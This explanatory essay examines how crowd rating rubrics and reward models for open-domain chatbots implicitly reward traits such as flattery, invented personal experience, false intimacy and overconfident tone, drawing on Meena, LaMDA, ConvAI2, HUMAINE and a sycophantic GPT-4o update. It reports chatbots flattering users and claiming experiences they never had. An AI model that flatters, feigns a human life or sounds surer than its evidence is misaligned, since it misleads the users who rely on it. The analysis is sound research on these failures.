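# How Crowd Ratings of Conversation Quality Shape a Chatbot's Character

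## How people rate chatbot conversations, and why the ratings bear on character

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some chatbots do a single job, such as booking a table, while open-domain chatbots will talk about anything. Developers of open-domain chatbots often pay people to rate the quality of conversations. They usually recruit these raters, or crowdworkers, online and pay them by the task. The raters chat with the program, or read conversations it has had, and judge whether its replies make sense and are interesting, and whether the exchange was enjoyable. Developers use the judgements to compare chatbots, decide which version to release and train the next one.

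Questions like these don't cover character, meaning a model's stable dispositions in conversation, such as candour, warmth or readiness to agree. But when developers keep the versions that score well, they also keep whatever dispositions helped raise those scores.

### Why chat has no answer key

In machine translation, a program can check a new translation against one made by a human. The best-known check of this kind, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that the two share. Researchers borrowed BLEU and similar word-overlap scores for chatbots, but they worked poorly. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) points out that chat has no "gold standard" to compare with, because many good replies to a remark share few words or none.

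*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a reasonable reply that gets a BLEU score of 0. Someone suggests going to see a movie. The model's reply agrees and mentions that a film about Turing is out, while the human reply on record turns the idea down and asks for something active.

The same researchers asked people to judge replies and checked whether the automatic scores tracked their judgements. In conversations from Twitter, the best word-overlap score had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human opinion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no score had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Inconsistent human ratings don't explain these results, because when Liu and colleagues split the judges at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. *Achieving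 Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports an even worse result for one version of BLEU, a word-overlap score. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.883, so chatbots with more overlap tended to get lower ratings from people.

Perplexity, an automatic measure of how well a model predicts what people say next, did better. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that it closely tracked human ratings across versions of Google's chatbot Meena. But it cannot replace human raters. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a developer can dramatically change people's opinion of a model by changing how it picks its words, while its perplexity stays almost the same. Another approach was to train a model to predict human scores. *Towards an Automatic Turing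 Test* (2017) describes an early model of this kind, which tracked human judgement far better than word overlap did, though such models still have to learn from human ratings.

### Three ways of asking

The Meena team had raters give each reply yes/no labels. The rater first decides whether the reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. If the user says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" earns both labels. The chatbot's score is the percentage of replies that earn each label.

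Raters can score a whole conversation on a numerical scale. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), each rater chatted with a model for six turns and then answered eight multiple-choice questions. The paper's measure of overall enjoyment was modeled on a chatbot competition that asked "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4.

The remaining format is a comparison. In one version that Smith and colleagues tested, the rater sees a reply from each of two models at every turn and picks the one they would prefer in a long conversation. The chat then continues from the chosen reply. Raters can also compare two complete conversations side by side.

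The rating format can change the result. See and colleagues built versions of their chatbot that used rarer, more specific words, and raters using a numerical scale did not find them clearly more interesting. When raters saw two conversations together and had to choose the more interesting chatbot, they picked one of the more specific versions over the baseline 84% of the time. See and colleagues suspect that people use a scale for "interesting" in different ways, and that some had been rating the set task instead of the chatbot. Smith and colleagues compared five rating methods and found that none was best overall. Comparing models reply by reply worked well when they were trained on different data, for instance, while comparing whole conversations was better at catching differences that emerge only over several turns.

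### From a score to a trained model

A *rubric* is the set of criteria and instructions that raters use to score a reply or a conversation. The score is supposed to measure a *construct*, a term from psychometrics (the science of measuring psychological attributes) for an attribute that nobody can observe directly. For example, a developer can count how many replies raters marked as interesting, but needs evidence to claim that this count measures interestingness.

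Raters are slow and cost money, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply and can score far more replies than any group of raters could read. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons between replies. Each comparison records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. A reward model trained this way may therefore accurately predict which of two replies a person will prefer without showing its developer why.

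A score affects a chatbot only when a developer uses it to choose between versions or to train one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses scores in training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. An error in a training score therefore affects the model itself, rather than only misinforming people who read the results.

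### The implicit specification

See and colleagues' experiment shows how a plain question about enjoyment can settle a point of character. They could set how often their chatbot asked questions. Raters' enjoyment peaked when about 66% of its replies contained a question, against 29% in the human conversations that served as its training data. The rating for being a good listener peaked lower, at about 49%. A developer who chose by enjoyment would therefore release a more inquisitive chatbot than one who chose by listening, though the word "enjoy" contains no instruction about curiosity. (The raters were following instructions to get to know their partner, and See and colleagues warn that people may have less patience with constant questions in real life.)

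A rubric's *implicit specification* is the behaviour it rewards once someone selects or trains a model on its scores, whether or not anyone wrote that behaviour down or wanted it. To show that a rubric can reward unwanted behaviour, the Meena team built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters marked 70% of its replies as making sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a much more human-like chatbot. A rubric that asked only about sense would have favoured evasiveness, so the team added the question about specificity, on which the trivial program scored zero.

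Later work treats the problem as general. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe reward as underspecified, meaning that it may favour some properties that merely correlate with people's preferences and that nobody meant to reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that tries to recover the specification from the data. A language model proposes written principles that might explain a set of comparisons, and the procedure tests how well another model can reproduce the original choices from them. The resulting principles are still open to interpretation. When Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed but applied them in two different ways, the verdicts matched only 73% of the time.

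So when does a criterion that never mentions character act as a specification of it?

### Permitting a trait and rewarding it

A rubric selects for a trait only if, among the replies the model could give, those with the trait tend to score higher than those without it. A rubric can therefore fail to forbid an undesirable trait without encouraging it.

In the tennis exchange, the reply about Roger Federer is specific, but it also implies that the program watches tennis. The Meena team offers it as an example of a specific reply, so their rubric permits the implied claim. The rubric doesn't necessarily reward such claims, though, because the program could have been just as specific without pretence by asking whether the user had seen Federer's last final.

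Suppose a model has 100 possible replies to the remark about tennis, and 30 of them claim some experience of the sport. A developer keeps only the replies that raters mark as specific. If raters mark 40% of both kinds of reply as specific, the developer keeps 40 replies, and 12 of them claim experience, so the share stays at 30%. If raters using the same rubric instead mark 60% of the replies that claim experience and 30% of the others, the developer keeps 39 replies, and 18 of them claim experience, so the share rises to 46%.

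This can happen even if raters don't like the claims. They may care only that a reply names players and tournaments, but if the model mostly names them while posing as a fan, selection will favour the pose too. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about seven collections of human comparisons. A model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause people's choices.

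Movva and colleagues also distinguish what a dataset of comparisons can measure from the preferences people express in it. If the two replies in every pair are equally flattering, people's choices can't show whether they prefer flattery. People received the same instruction for starting conversations in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, but the replies they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies that were meant to reflect diverse values, and these varied more in content. Preferences also differed between groups of raters. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, which the annotators of PRISM and another dataset, HH-RLHF, marked down. An implicit specification therefore depends on who does the rating and which replies they see,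 as well as on the wording of the rubric.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formal version of the condition for a standard training method. In their analysis, training on a reward can amplify a tendency but does not create it, and training has little effect on a trait that a model almost always or almost never shows. They then tested prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the top-scoring reply from larger pools made agreement more common, while on the rest it made agreement less common.

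### Flattery, invented detail and false intimacy

Three traits make good test cases, since each could plausibly raise a score and each can mislead the user.

*Flattery* is more praise than something deserves, as when a chatbot calls a mediocre business plan brilliant. It is one form of *sycophancy*, which is agreement or praise that a model gives because it pleases the user rather than because it is warranted. A chatbot that agrees with a user's wrong sum is also being sycophantic, even if it doesn't compliment the user.

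*Invented detail* is specific content with no basis in fact. Examples include a made-up date, a made-up quotation, and a model's description of an experience it has not had, such as an evening watching tennis.

*False intimacy* covers signals of closeness, shared life or mutual feeling that misrepresent what the model is or its relation to the user. For example, a chatbot might tell someone it lay awake worrying about them. Kindness alone does not qualify. The traits can overlap, since an invented childhood memory may also suggest a bond.

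A rubric can cover such things directly. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, drew up 16 yes/no labels for chatbot replies, including one for replies that share information about the bot's "life or experiences" and another for invented or inaccurate facts.

Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the constitution's content directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style, among other things (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Developers use these documents alongside ratings. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with an extra reward signal based on users'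 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably contributed. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch.

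## What the rating instructions say

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe a character deliberately and at length. A rating rubric may be only a few sentences long, but a reader can study it the same way, by checking which replies raters must fail and which they can judge by their own taste.

### Meena's two questions

Meena's raters judged each reply for sense and then, if it passed, for specificity. To pass the first test, a reply had to be "completely reasonable in context". Raters failed it if anything seemed off, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

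Adiwardana and colleagues meant the question about whether a reply makes sense to cover consistency too. In one of their examples, B says they like films, mostly science fiction, and A asks for a favourite. "I love Back to the Future" would pass, but "I don't like movies" would fail because it contradicts B's earlier remark. A chatbot in B's place would therefore pass by keeping up the claim, even though it has never watched a film. If it corrected its own false claim partway through the conversation, it would risk failing for contradiction.

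The question about specificity is meant to catch evasive replies. The trivial "I don't know" program described earlier, which the team called GenericBot, scored 70% for sense and zero for specificity, so its SSA (the average of the two) was 35%. DialoGPT scored eight points lower for sense, but 39% of its replies were specific, which brought its SSA to 51%. Adiwardana and colleagues add that entrants in Turing test contests, where programs try to pass for human, were often deliberately vague.

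Rating replies for specificity also penalizes some good ones. A reply fails if it could serve in many other conversations, so "I don't know" fails even when it is the honest answer. Read literally, the rule also fails "I'm so sorry" as a response to news of a death. On a fixed set of test conversations, raters marked 94% of human replies as sensible but only 69% as specific. The team called SSA a proxy for human likeness, but a chatbot can keep raising its score by being more specific than people are. A chatbot that followed the rubric literally would be talkative and always have something to add.

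The team tried other questions in pilot studies but settled on these two because raters understood them easily, extra questions added no information, and raters agreed less on more subjective ones. The rubric's coverage therefore depended partly on what was easy to rate. It left out personality and factuality, which Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, named as attributes that later work might consider.

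### What the tennis example contains

Raters learned what "specific" meant mainly from an example about tennis. If A says they love tennis, B's reply counts as specific if it is "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" but not if it is "That's nice".

The reply is specific mostly because it names a player. It also agrees with A and claims a shared taste ("Me too") and a habit of watching Federer play ("I can't get enough"). The definition of specificity doesn't require the agreement or either claim.

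*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Google's next family of chatbots, gives a second example. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" scores 0, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. The added sentence earns the point even though it only expresses more liking and gives no information about the contest. Both of Google's passing examples agree with the user and claim a human enthusiasm.

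A reply can easily pass without doing either. B could ask about Federer's last final, or even be a little contrary by saying, "It's an odd game to score, though: 15, 30, then 40." That reply is specific to tennis, but it doesn't offer praise, express a shared taste, or claim anything about B's life.

The rubric didn't require a reply to invent anything or to agree. But the instructions gave raters only one example of a passing reply, and a rater who used that example as a template might look for its warmth as well as its link to tennis.

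Some of Meena's published sample replies follow the same pattern. When a speaker names Fiji as their favourite island, Meena answers that it has been there once and that it's "the most beautiful place I've ever been". This reply is labelled both sensible and specific, even though the visit is invented and the instructions told raters to fail anything factually wrong. In a longer version of the conversation, Meena has to say what is nice about Fiji and answers "Just a beautiful place", which is labelled only sensible.

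### Interestingness and the gate

As Google's models improved, Thoppilan and colleagues found that sense and specificity no longer measured everything they wanted. They imagined someone asking how to throw a ball. "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" makes sense and is specific to the question, but it is useless. A more satisfying answer would describe the grip and the swing of the arm. They added a score for interestingness and replaced SSA with SSI, the average of the three scores.

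The wording that raters received is broader than this rationale. It told them to choose "Interesting" if the reply would probably "catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", and also for anything "insightful, unexpected, or witty". "Insightful" suggests that the content should be sound, but any one of these qualities is enough, and a false claim can be unexpected or catch someone's attention. The better answer about throwing a ball is useful because it is detailed and correct, and the wording mentions neither quality.

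The instructions also told raters to choose the negative label when they were unsure. If they doubted that a reply made sense, they should choose "Does not make sense". If they doubted that it was specific, or if it seemed "at all generic", they should choose "Not specific". A reply that was monotonous and predictable, or that left them unsure, was "Not interesting". A plain, correct answer can easily be predictable, so these defaults favour replies that stand out.

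Five raters judged each reply on sense, specificity and interestingness, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each. If a rater didn't answer "yes" on sense, the reply automatically got a "no" from that rater on the other two criteria. If the rater didn't answer "yes" on specificity, it automatically got a "no" on interestingness. A reply received the label for a criterion if at least three raters answered "yes" on it.

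Suppose four of the five raters find a reply sensible, three of those four find it specific, and two of those three find it interesting. The reply counts as sensible and specific but not as interesting, because at least three raters must say "yes" to all three questions for it to count as interesting. Interestingness can therefore never exceed specificity, which can never exceed sensibleness. Under these rules, GenericBot's Meena ratings would give it an interestingness score of zero and an SSI of about 23%.

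The gate should protect against invented detail, because a rater who notices a factual error should fail the reply on sense, and the reply then loses the other two labels as well, however witty it is. But this depends on the rater noticing the error, and the instructions for these three questions tell raters to use common sense and don't ask them to look anything up. Other LaMDA raters did check facts, under separate instructions that exclude a speaker's claims about itself. Thoppilan and colleagues also acknowledge that they made only limited efforts to clarify their instructions through repeated redesign.

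### Who raters think is speaking

LaMDA's instructions call the speakers "A" and "B" and describe their conversations as "hypothetical, not real conversations from users". The rater judges B's replies, but the instructions never mention that B is a chatbot.

This hides the fact that B is a program, which would expose many of its claims as false. Between two people, a remark about loving Federer is ordinary, so a rater has no reason to call it factually wrong. A more candid reply, in which B said that it was a program and had never watched a match, might even be rated worse. A rater picturing two friends could find it confusing or out of context, and the instructions say to fail a reply if anything seems off. Because the conversation is called "hypothetical", there is also no real person for a false claim to mislead.

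The framing has advantages too. Raters who don't know that B is a machine can't mark it up or down for being one. The instructions also tell raters to assume they can see all of A and B's past contact, so a careful rater should fail a reply in which B recalls a holiday the two took together. This rules out an invented shared past, which is one kind of false intimacy, but B can still invent a past of its own.

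Adiwardana and colleagues told raters at the start of Meena's interactive tests that they would be chatting with an experimental chatbot. Raters talked with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled each of its replies. The researchers wanted them to look for human-like qualities instead of trying to expose a machine, as judges do in a Turing test.

A person who knows that one speaker is a chatbot can recognize a claim as false even if it would be plausible in a conversation between two anonymous speakers. When Meena told one person that it had heard a joke in the food court of a mall, the person replied, "wow, i didn't know you could walk!" The rubric doesn't explain how to rate claims like Meena's. A rater could fail the trip to the mall as factually wrong, or pass it as a reasonable thing for a human-like speaker to say. The team's stated aim of measuring human likeness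 supports the second reading. Knowing about the chatbot also changes what people say, since they sometimes make unusual remarks to test a program's limits.

### Questions about enjoyment and company

Other rubrics ask about the rater's experience of a whole conversation. The enjoyment question quoted earlier comes from ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition described in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019). The organisers gave the rater and the model each a persona, a short list of made-up personal facts such as "I have four children", and told the rater to get to know their partner. After four to six turns, the rater answered the enjoyment question on its four-point scale. See and colleagues labelled the points "Not at all", "A little", "Somewhat" and "A lot".

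The question calls the chatbot a "user", and the task required it to play a person with an invented life. In one conversation that scored 4 out of 4, the winning model plays someone who lives in California, draws portraits of their favourite cars and loves shopping at the American supermarket chain Kroger. Within the competition this is role-play, and it deceives nobody about the rules of the task. But a developer who uses the same question to rate a chatbot that is supposed to speak as itself is using a measure designed for a different situation.

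Raters also give no reasons for their scores. The model from the AI company Hugging Face had the best automatic scores but got 2.68 for enjoyment, while the winner got 3.11. The organisers had to read the conversations to work out why, and they tentatively blamed the model's constant questions. Over 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, while humans did so 12 times. The organisers also collected ratings from unpaid volunteers, one of whom gave 5 out of 5 to an exchange in which they had mostly typed "Bye". They discarded the volunteers' ratings.

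Small choices of wording also matter in See and colleagues' other questions. They measured interest by asking, "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" The conversation includes the rater's own messages and the assigned task, which fits their suspicion that some people had rated the task. Their listening question asked how much the partner "seem[ed]" to pay attention, so a chatbot could score well by convincingly appearing attentive. The curiosity question is unusual because its last option is "Asked about me too much". The best answer is the one before it, "Asked about me a good amount". The enjoyment question has no option for too much, and neither do Google's rubrics for specificity and interestingness.

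*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) replaces the rating scale with a choice between two chatbots. A rater reads two finished conversations side by side, tries to ignore the other person in each, and answers a question comparing the chatbots. For engagingness, the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The rater has talked to neither chatbot, so the answer is a prediction, and any compliments the chatbots gave were meant for someone else.

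To measure interestingness, raters choose between the speakers as if they "had to say one of these speakers is interesting and one is boring". They cannot answer that both are dull. Another question, "Which speaker sounds more human?", comes closest to an explicit request for pretence. If one chatbot mentions its childhood and the other admits to being a program, a rater who answers accurately will pick the first.

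Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings and kept those that produced the most agreement among raters. For each of their two tasks, they tested the wordings on a single pair of conversations, in which a human was clearly better than a weak, repetitive model. Such a pair can show that raters understand a question in an easy case, but not how they would apply the same words to two fluent chatbots, one of which flatters. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) nonetheless reused the engagingness question word for word for Facebook's chatbot, including in tests where a model talked to itself.

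In Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, the raters were ordinary Alexa customers. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives the question that followed each conversation: "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Users answered with one to five stars. The word "socialbot" makes clear that the partner is a machine. Raters were judging their own conversations, so any flattery was addressed to them. Answering was optional, and *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) notes that only some users did.

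Users may want to speak to a socialbot again for many reasons. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, some users expected accurate answers, while others wanted a friendly, empathetic listener. A five-star rating doesn't show which of these the socialbot provided. When the organisers recruited a separate group of users to rate their conversations for engagement, the average was 2.4, compared with about 3 for all users. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people are harsher when they scrutinise one quality than when they rate the overall experience, though the two groups also contained different people.

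### Current preference tasks

Recent preference comparisons often give raters even less guidance on what makes a reply good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store information about their users, people see two answers side by side and choose the one they "would prefer to receive". The five options run from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The instructions stress overall preference and deliberately avoid suggesting that a more personalised answer is better. This is sensible for finding out what people like. But if a developer trains a model on these ratings, the raters' tastes determine what counts as a good reply wherever the instructions don't.

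Small changes of verb also matter. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a task in which raters answer the question "Which answer would you prefer to like or endorse?" Someone might enjoy receiving a flattering answer but not want to endorse it. Raters also judge which answer looks more like one written by a real user of the platform, and are instructed to treat the two judgements as distinct. ACUTE-Eval likewise separates humanness from engagingness, whereas human likeness is part of SSA's aim.

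Naming a virtue also leaves raters much to interpret. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives an example from a task with the instruction "Determine which response is more helpful." Someone asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The reply marked as chosen talks about condiments and adds that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". This is a single example, but it shows that asking for helpfulness does not reliably exclude an absurd claim. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people who share values may still disagree about what "helpful" means. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". LaMDA's raters could answer "maybe", but the scoring counted it as a "no".

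The table sets out the main criteria. The wording for sensibleness, specificity and interestingness comes from the instructions that Thoppilan and colleagues published.

| Criterion | Wording | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness (SSA and SSI) | Fail the reply "if anything seems off", including if it is "factually wrong" | Nonsense, contradictions and errors that the rater notices | Plausible falsehoods, including claims about the speaker's own life |
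| Specificity (SSA and SSI) | Fail a reply that "could be used in dozens of different contexts" | Stock replies, including an honest "I don't know" | Whether the detail is true, and whether the reply agrees or flatters |
| Interestingness (SSI) | "catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", or "insightful, unexpected, or witty" | Monotonous and predictable replies | Whether the surprising part is true or useful |
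| Enjoyment (ConvAI2) | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | No particular behaviour | Why the rater enjoyed it |
| Engagingness (ACUTE-Eval) | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | No particular behaviour | Whether either speaker is honest, or good company at all |
| Humanness (ACUTE-Eval) | "Which speaker sounds more human?" | Mechanical replies and, in effect, admitting to being a program | Whether the human-sounding claims are true |
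| Willingness to return (Alexa Prize) | "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" | No particular behaviour | Whether the user wanted facts, amusement or sympathy |
| Overall preference (2026) | Choose the answer the rater "would prefer to receive" | No particular behaviour | Every reason for the choice, unless the rater adds a note |

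## How raters arrive at a score

Raters use their own judgement where a rubric leaves a point open. Psychologists have studied such judgements for more than a century and found several recurring errors. Random errors have little effect on a chatbot's average score because they largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but errors that push most ratings in the same direction shift the average.

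### One impression behind several scores

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined ratings of aviation cadets on an army scale that scored each quality separately. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports that when one judge rated 137 cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated with flying ability at 0.67 on average. These correlations looked too high, because physique is a poor guide to intelligence and flying is a specialised skill. Thorndike concluded that the judges had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence their other scores. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*.

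A high correlation does not prove a halo effect, because good qualities sometimes go together. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, argues that researchers have not managed to separate true halo from illusory halo, and it recommends that applied studies stop using measures of halo for now. The same problem arises with chatbots, since a more capable model is often better at several things.

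*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings by people who read transcripts of chatbots making recommendations. The raters scored qualities such as satisfaction, trust and rapport, but many of these scores reflected a single overall signal of quality, which the paper calls a strong halo effect.

A much larger study, HUMAINE, comes from Prolific, a company that sells access to human participants. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a topic of their choice, sending every message to both, for at least three turns (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). The participant then picks the better model, or declares a tie, on four measures: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. Participants also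 choose an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) covers 51 models and 23,707 people in the UK and US. Prolific has a commercial interest in the value of human ratings, and its *Beyond Technical Evals* lists AI labs among HUMAINE's intended users.

Prolific ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few influences that could explain many answers. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance across the five questions. Prolific attributes this to a halo effect, in which each person's answers mostly reflect a single overall preference for one model. This is plausible, but the answers could also agree because some models are better all round, and because the overall choice is supposed to reflect the other four answers. Prolific's best predictions of people's choices were right about 66% of the time, and it thinks the match with the 65% is probably no coincidence. The match is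 weak evidence, because a share of variance and a success rate in guessing between two options are different quantities.

In about 17% of the votes with a clear winner, participants preferred the losing model on at least one of the four dimensions, so they did not simply repeat their overall choice on every question. In an earlier run with 28 models, Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or ordinary conversations may have given people little basis for judging trustworthiness. Either way, people often chose a winner without judging it more trustworthy.

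### Mismatched replies and missed errors

An experiment can avoid the problem of true halo by changing people's overall impression of a reply without changing the quality they are judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in the first of two studies in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 single replies, rather than conversations, from four language models and from human writers. The replies answered requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

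One group of raters marked whether each reply contained any of ten errors:

- harmful or offensive content
- poor grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's scope, for example by acting like a person
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A different group gave the same replies an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

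The researchers also included "distractors", replies a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes a reply irrelevant but doesn't make its facts less true, and raters were instructed to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked the distractors down for relevance, and their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions.

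The researchers created the mismatches themselves, so this result is causal. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decided a reply was bad and then expected it to contain errors. Some raters may instead have read "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this question", despite the instructions.

The researchers used a Lasso regression to see which errors affected the overall scores. This method estimates how many points each error takes off and drops errors that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten types lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request. The types with no measurable effect were also the rarest. Raters marked one of these, going beyond a chatbot's scope, in fewer than 1% of replies, so the study can't show how much people mind a chatbot that acts like a person.

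The regression is correlational, and its results depend on how well the first group spotted errors. If that group missed many false statements, the regression would underestimate how much a false statement lowers the score. Raters agreed least about factual errors, which take the most work to check.

### Trust in confident speakers

For their second study, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 outputs and used hidden instructions to vary the models' tone. Some instructions told a model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and others to be authoritative and persuasive. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote in its cautious reply that it didn't know much about the drink, and described ordinary gin instead. Its confident reply began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe. The researchers also varied the complexity of the language.

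A change of tone might change the number of real errors, so the researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each error type. The table shows the percentage of replies, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing an error.

| Tone of the instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented request, raters | Misrepresented request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
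| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

By the researchers' count, confident replies contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones. Raters reported them less than a third as often, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

This is experimental evidence that the instruction to sound confident widened the gap between the errors raters reported and the errors the researchers found. Tone may not have been the only cause, because cautious replies tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also produced the labels used for comparison, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased.

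Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say that the direction of cause is hard to determine, since good replies may come across as more assertive. The wording of the question may also have strengthened the correlation, because raters were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" and a good answer is often more persuasive. But a separate group scored assertiveness, so the correlation can't be due to individual raters letting one score influence the other.

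The experiment gives more direct evidence that tone affects the overall score. Raters gave slightly higher quality ratings to replies written under the confident instruction than to replies with no special instruction, and they rated replies written under the cautious instruction lowest. A developer who selected by these scores would put a chatbot that admits uncertainty at a disadvantage, even if it made fewer mistakes.

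The researchers also looked for an effect of training. They compared Cohere's Command, which had been fine-tuned on preference scores, with Meta's Llama 2, whose training used a reward model. Llama 2's replies were more assertive than Command's at the same quality rating. The two models differ in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Later studies point in the same direction, though they don't repeat the experiment. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about how much people rely on a model's answers, not how they score them. In HUMAINE, replies whose confidence better matched their accuracy were slightly less likely to win, with odds about 9% lower for each standard deviation of advantage in calibration. This result is correlational, and a language model, not a fact-checker, judged the calibration. Achieving the user's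 goal had a larger, positive effect in the same analysis, so people did reward useful content.

The evidence on length has changed. In the first study by Hosking and colleagues, raters preferred longer replies until repetition became a problem. Prolific found that longer replies were, if anything, slightly less likely to win.

### Earlier questions and shared opinions

A rater's answer can depend on what came before it. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to an earlier reference point, such as the first score a rater gave or an example in the instructions. An *order effect* is any change in answers caused by the order of the questions or replies.

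Hosking and colleagues report an order effect. Raters who first used a checklist to look for errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than did scores from raters who had not seen the checklist. They conclude that the checklist primed the raters. But they compared the checklist group's overall scores with error marks from the same group. If a rater wrongly believed that a reply contained a false claim, that belief would affect both answers, even if the checklist had no influence. A cleaner test would compare the group's overall scores with error marks made by other people.

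The order of questions could also matter in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, where participants choose the overall winner after answering the four specific questions. Being asked about trust might lead someone to give it more weight in that choice. Prolific hasn't reported a version with the overall question first.

People also tend to like others who share their opinions, so a chatbot that answers "Me too" to a remark about tennis could get a higher rating. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, a 2024 comparison of human and AI judges cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that people were less sensitive to errors and gave priority to replies that shared their stance, while advanced AI judges put more emphasis on correctness. HUMAINE likewise found a small advantage for sycophantic replies. These results concern agreement with what someone has said, and don't show that raters prefer a chatbot that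 resembles them in age or background.

### Who the raters are

Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, but that figure refers to how engaged raters were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments. Prolific also grouped votes by the pattern of their answers, such as every dimension favouring the winner or one going against it. These patterns had almost no association with demographic group (about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1). The factor analysis gave nearly the same result in every group.

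Even so, groups can rank models differently. In the earlier run, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one.

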